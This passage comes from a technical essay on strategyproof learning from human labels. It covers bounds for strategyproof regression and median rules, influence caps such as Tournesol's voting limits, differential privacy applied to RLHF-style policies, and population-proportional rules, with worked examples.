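Chen and colleagues also showed that any strategyproof rule can have at least twice the squared error of least squares. The best known guarantee for a deterministic rule was at most *k* times the error of least squares, where *k* is the number of people, which left a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds.

*Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) closed the gap by showing that the best possible factor for a linear function with *d* coefficients is *d* + 1, however many people report. The paper's rule weights each person's absolute error by $\sqrt{\tau_i}$, where the leverage score $\tau_i$ measures how easily the fit can bend towards that person's label. Someone whose point is far from all the others has high leverage. The scores add up to *d*.

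The proof compares the errors $\hat r$ of this fit with the errors $r^*$ of least squares. Part of $\hat r$ lies in directions that no linear function can change. That part is the same for both fits, so its squared length is at most $\|r^*\|^2$. The length of the other part is at most

$$\sum_i\sqrt{\tau_i}\,|\hat r_i|\;\le\;\sum_i\sqrt{\tau_i}\,|r_i^*|\;\le\;\sqrt d\,\|r^*\|.$$

The first inequality holds because the rule minimises the weighted sum, and the second is Cauchy-Schwarz. Squaring and adding the two parts gives $(d+1)\|r^*\|^2$.

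Randomising can lower the price a great deal, depending on how people feel about errors. Huang and colleagues draw about *d*/2 people at random, fit their labels exactly, and use the remaining freedom to minimise everyone's squared error. If people want a small expected absolute error, honesty is optimal and the factor drops to

$$2-\frac{1}{\lceil d/2\rceil+1}.$$

For ten coefficients this is 1.83 rather than 11. If people instead want a small expected squared error, no randomised rule can guarantee a factor below *d* + 1.

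### People who care about many points

Without the single-point assumption, a labeller can gain by misreporting. Suppose a system fits one constant, the median of all reported values. Labeller 1's true values are 0, 0 and 10, and two other people have one value each, 4 and 6. If everyone reports truthfully, the median is 4 and labeller 1's average error is 14/3. If she instead reports 0, 0 and 0, the median falls to 0 and her average error on her true values falls to 10/3.

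Dekel and colleagues fix this by replacing each person's labels with her own median before taking the overall median. Labeller 1's labels then become 0, 0 and 0 without her having to lie. Balkanski and Zhu (2024), in *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, report that this rule at most triples the total absolute error, and that no deterministic strategyproof rule does better.

The factor of 3 comes from taking a median twice. Suppose the rule's answer $a$ is above the best constant $a^*$ by a distance $D$. At least half of the replaced labels are at or above $a$. Each of these is the median of one labeller's original labels, so at least half of that labeller's original labels are at or above $a$ too. At least a quarter of all the original labels are therefore at or above $a$, and the average error at $a^*$ is at least $D/4$. Moving from $a^*$ to $a$ adds at most $D$ to the error on three quarters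 of the labels and removes $D$ from the error on the rest, so the average error rises by at most $D/2$. This increase is at most twice the error at $a^*$, which makes the error at $a$ at most three times the error at $a^*$.

A designer with her own estimate of the answer can do better by adding copies of that estimate to the data. Balkanski and Zhu prove that, for any $\gamma$ between 0 and 2, the factor can be $1+\gamma$ if the estimate is right and $1+4/\gamma$ if it is wrong. At $\gamma = 0.5$, these factors are 1.5 and 9.

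### From a sample to a distribution

People may care about a whole distribution of points, but the designer can label only a sample of it. Dekel and colleagues treat the sample as if it were the whole distribution. A rule that is strategyproof when people care only about the sample stays nearly strategyproof when they care about the whole distribution.

Let $R(f)$ be a person's expected error over her true distribution and $\hat R(f)$ her average error on *n* sampled points with their true labels. If honesty leads to *f* and a misreport leads to *g*, her gain is

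$$R(f)-R(g)=\big[R(f)-\hat R(f)\big]+\big[\hat R(f)-\hat R(g)\big]+\big[\hat R(g)-R(g)\big].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because the rule is strategyproof on the sample. If $\hat R$ and *R* differ by at most $\Delta$, her gain is at most $2\Delta$. They must be this close for every allowed function at once, a property called uniform convergence, because she can see her points before choosing a lie and so has some choice over *g*.

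Richer classes of functions need larger samples, since they are more likely to contain a function that does well on the sample by luck. By standard results in learning theory, a gain of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ needs a number of labels per person of order

$$n\;\approx\;\frac{D+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where *D* is now the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data. For linear functions *D* = *d*. If features and parameters have length at most 1 and labels lie between −1 and 1, another standard bound doesn't depend on *d* at all. It gives a gain of at most $9.4/\sqrt n$ at $\delta$ = 0.05, so about 8,900 labels per person bring the gain below 0.1.

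These formulas contain neither the coverage coefficient $\kappa_i$ nor the curvature $\gamma$ that weakened the bounds for comparisons. The learner only has to measure errors on points like the ones the person cares about, and doesn't have to recover a parameter. But the argument requires a rule that is exactly strategyproof on the sample, and Dekel and colleagues' double median works only for simple classes, such as constants and lines through the origin.

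### What changes with comparisons

The proof above does not apply to a logistic fit to comparisons, because such a fit does not minimise absolute error, even though a labeller who marks one of two answers cannot exaggerate a single label. Her aim also differs, since she cares about the answers the system gives rather than whether it predicts her marks. Those answers may be unlike any in her pairs. If they are, closeness on the distribution of training pairs does not guarantee her anything about the finished system.

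Uniform convergence can still extend the result for pooled training with sampled answers. When the system faces exactly the pairs that people labelled, nobody can gain more than about 0.28/*k*. If it instead faces new pairs from the same distribution, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the decomposition above adds to this bound twice the largest gap between a labeller's utility on the labelled pairs and on the whole distribution. With *kn* labelled pairs, this gap is of order $\sqrt{d/(kn)}$. For *d* = 10, *k* = 100 and *n* = 1,000, it is about 0.01 if the constant is 1, so the bound on the gain rises from 0.003 to about 0.023.

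### Capping one person's influence

Suppose any one person can move the outcome by at most *L* by changing her report, and each unit of movement changes her utility by at most *c*. Then she can gain at most *cL* by misreporting, whatever the others report. This bound does not require the rule to be strategyproof, even in special cases. From here on, *L* is a cap on influence, not on the length of a feature vector.

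Pooled training with a penalty $\frac\rho2\|\theta\|^2$ also caps each labeller's influence, as the following calculation shows, which is not taken from any of these papers. Let features and parameters have length at most 1. If one labeller supplies a share $1/k$ of the labels, changing them shifts the slope of the average loss by at most $2/k$. The penalty makes the slope rise at a rate of at least $\rho$, so the fitted parameter moves by at most $2/(\rho k)$. If the system samples between two answers, each answer's probability changes by at most $1/(\rho k)$ and the labeller's expected utility by at most $2/(\rho k)$.

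For $\rho$ = 0.25 and 100 labellers, the bound is 0.08. This is weaker than 0.28/*k*, but it holds for any mixture of queries and with the penalty, where the exact formula fails. The drawback is that the system responds only weakly to the labels. If every pair differs by one unit of a single feature and every labeller always chooses the answer with more of it, the system still gives that answer only 74% of the time.

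Like the 0.28/*k* bound, this bound holds only if the system samples its answers. If it always gives the top-scoring answer, no finite *c* exists.

### Lipschitz-resilience and Tournesol

Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, prove a cap of this kind for individual comparisons. Their models let people say how strongly they prefer one option, up to a maximum $r_{\max}$, and give each option its own score. A Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma^2$ pulls the scores towards zero. Adding, removing or changing one comparison then moves the whole list of scores by at most

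$$4\sqrt2\,r_{\max}\sigma^2.$$

This property is called Lipschitz-resilience. The proof is like the one for the penalty. A comparison affects the slope for only two scores, by at most $2r_{\max}$ each, and the prior limits how far the best fit moves in response. The cap disappears if people can express preferences of unlimited strength, as in the Gaussian version of the model.

The bound can be loose. With $r_{\max}$ = 1 and $\sigma^2$ = 50, reversing a person's only comparison from one extreme to the other moves her scores by about 14 in the uniform model, while the bound is 283. The bound also applies to each comparison separately, so it protects against misclicks better than against someone who misreports all *n* of her comparisons.

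The Tournesol platform, where volunteers compare YouTube videos by how widely they would recommend them, adds a cap for each person. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024), in *Solidago*, describe how it turns over 190,000 comparisons into public scores. An algorithm first computes each contributor's own scores $x_u$ with the uniform model and puts them on a common scale. Leaving out the allowance for uncertainty and treating upward and downward pulls alike, a video's overall score is the number *m* that minimises

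$$\frac{m^2}{2L}+\sum_u w_u\,|m-x_u|,$$

where $w_u$ is contributor *u*'s voting right, at most 1. Setting the slope to zero gives *m* = *L* × (votes pulling up − votes pulling down). Each contributor therefore adds at most *L*, however extreme her own score is.

Tournesol uses *L* = 0.1 and displays a score *m* as $100m/\sqrt{1+m^2}$. Two contributors can raise *m* to at most 0.2, which displays as 19.6. The platform recommends only videos that reach 20, so a video needs support from at least three contributors, who can raise its displayed score to 28.7.

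The platform aims for the 20th percentile instead of the median, to favour videos that few people dislike. That requires upward pulls to be a quarter as strong as downward ones. (The definition in *Solidago* reverses these strengths, but the proof in its appendix has them right.) With the weaker upward pulls, two contributors would reach only about 5, and it would take nine to pass 20.

A person could get around a cap on each contributor's influence by opening several accounts. For each video, Hoang and colleagues therefore limit the total voting rights that untrusted accounts receive beyond their trust to 2 plus a tenth of the trusted total. If no trusted account has rated a video, fake accounts can raise its score to at most 19.6, however many there are. A trusted user can vouch for fake accounts, but Hoang and colleagues prove that the trust she creates this way is at most four times her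 own. One fully trusted person could therefore, in principle, control five votes, enough to raise a video's score to 44.7 if upward pulls have full strength.

A contributor who wants the overall score close to her own gains nothing by misreporting under the simplified formula, because the formula is an absolute-error fit with a convex penalty. The cap matters for a contributor who wants a video promoted regardless of its merits. She can raise *m* by at most 2*L* by switching her pull from down to up.

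In simulations with 30 users, a small *L* protected the scores better when many users were untrustworthy, and a larger *L* made the scores more accurate when most users were trustworthy. A small *L* also keeps the scores of good videos near zero until enough people have rated them.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy caps a person's influence on probabilities. A randomised algorithm has privacy level $\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}$ if changing one person's data never multiplies the probability of any outcome by more than $e^{\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}}$. Computer scientists introduced it to protect personal data, but Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar pointed out in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) that it also limits the reward for lying. If utilities range from 0 to *U*, a misreport multiplies expected utility by at most $e^{\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}}$, so

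$$\text{gain}_i\;\le\;\big(e^{\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}}-1\big)\,U.$$

Their exponential mechanism chooses each outcome with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. The usual RLHF policy, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$, has the same form. Suppose *r* is the average of *k* separate reward estimates, one per labeller, each capped between −1 and 1. One labeller can change the average for any answer by at most 2/*k*. Allowing for the change in the normalising constant as well, she can multiply an answer's probability by at most $e^{4/(k\beta)}$. Her gain is then at most

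$$2\big(e^{4/(k\beta)}-1\big).$$

This holds for any number of possible answers and any number of comparisons per person, because the cap applies even to inaccurate estimates. Estimation error can still reduce welfare. With exact estimates, the policy's welfare is within $\beta\ln(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*))$ of the maximum, where $y^*$ is the best answer.

In the allergy-warning example, any strategyproof rule loses at least 0.34 in one of the two populations. A rule that lets labellers gain slightly by misreporting can do much better. Suppose there are 10,000 labellers, $\beta$ = 0.05, and the initial model is neutral between warning and not warning. With exact estimates, the averaged rule chooses the better answer more than 99.9% of the time in both populations, and no labeller can gain more than 0.016.

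Unlike the medians' guarantee, the bound also limits vote trading. Two labellers acting together can each gain at most 0.032 in this case. But if all of the 70% who mildly dislike warnings exaggerate up to the cap, the average weight changes from 0.23 to −0.4 and the system stops giving warnings.

A labeller with so little influence also has little reason to label carefully, but payments can provide one. *Truthful Linear Regression* (Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett, 2015) combines differentially private regression with payments, for people who care about their privacy but not about what the fitted model does.

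### Limiting a group to its share

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* bounds what a group of like-minded people can obtain. For each answer $y_i$, let $u_i$ be the share of people who prefer it to the rival it does worst against. The paper's rule selects $y_i$ with probability $u_i/\sum_j u_j$. The share of people whose favourite is $y_i$ is at most $u_i$, because they all prefer it to every rival.

Suppose 40% of people rank three answers *a*, *b*, *c*, another 35% rank them *b*, *a*, *c*, and 25% rank them *c*, *a*, *b*.

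| Answer | $u_i$ if all are honest | Probability | $u_i$ if the 35% report *b*, *c*, *a* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.65 | 52% | 0.40 | 40% |
| *b* | 0.35 | 28% | 0.35 | 35% |
| *c* | 0.25 | 20% | 0.25 | 25% |

The lie hurts *a* by making *c* look like a stronger rival, and *b* gains 7 percentage points. In general, a group with population share *w* and favourite $y_i$ cannot push its answer's probability above

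$$\frac{u_i}{u_i+1-w}\;\le\;\frac{w+1}{2},$$

because the other groups' favourites keep values of *u* that add up to at least 1 − *w*. The appendix derives the same limit when every group misreports strategically. In that case each group still truthfully reports its favourite and lies only about the rest of its ranking.

The simpler limit is weak for small groups. It caps the probability after the lie rather than the gain, and it allows a group with 1% of the population to reach 50.5%. Measured gains were much smaller. In an experiment with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, one group's manipulation raised its favourite's probability by an average of 0.061 under RLHF and 0.0009 under a version of the proposed rule that favours widely preferred films. The original rule chose less popular films in exchange for its protection against manipulation. Its choices beat a randomly chosen film 60%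 of the time, against 78% for RLHF.

### Comparing the bounds

| Source of the bound | What the designer needs | Do more labellers lower it? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians with separate intervals | Features that fill a box, and pairs that cover all of them | No | Welfare, when preferences are skewed |
| Uniform convergence | A rule that is strategyproof on the sample, and a sample of what each person cares about | No | The rule's own loss, such as a factor of 3 |
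| Penalty with sampled answers | A limit on rewards and features | Yes, as 1/*k* | Timid answers |
| Tournesol's cap | A way to stop people from opening many accounts | No, *L* is fixed | Low scores for videos with few ratings |
| Differential privacy | A capped reward estimate for each labeller | Yes, roughly as 1/*k* | Up to $\beta\ln(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*))$ |
| Population-proportional rule | The share of people who prefer each answer to each other | Only if they shrink the group's share | Less popular answers |

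The choice between these approaches depends largely on the number of labellers. With ten labellers and $\beta = 0.05$, the privacy bound is far above the largest possible gain, and raising $\beta$ enough to make the bound useful would keep the system close to its initial model. A strategyproof regression rule works as well for ten people as for ten thousand, if its assumptions about what they want are correct.
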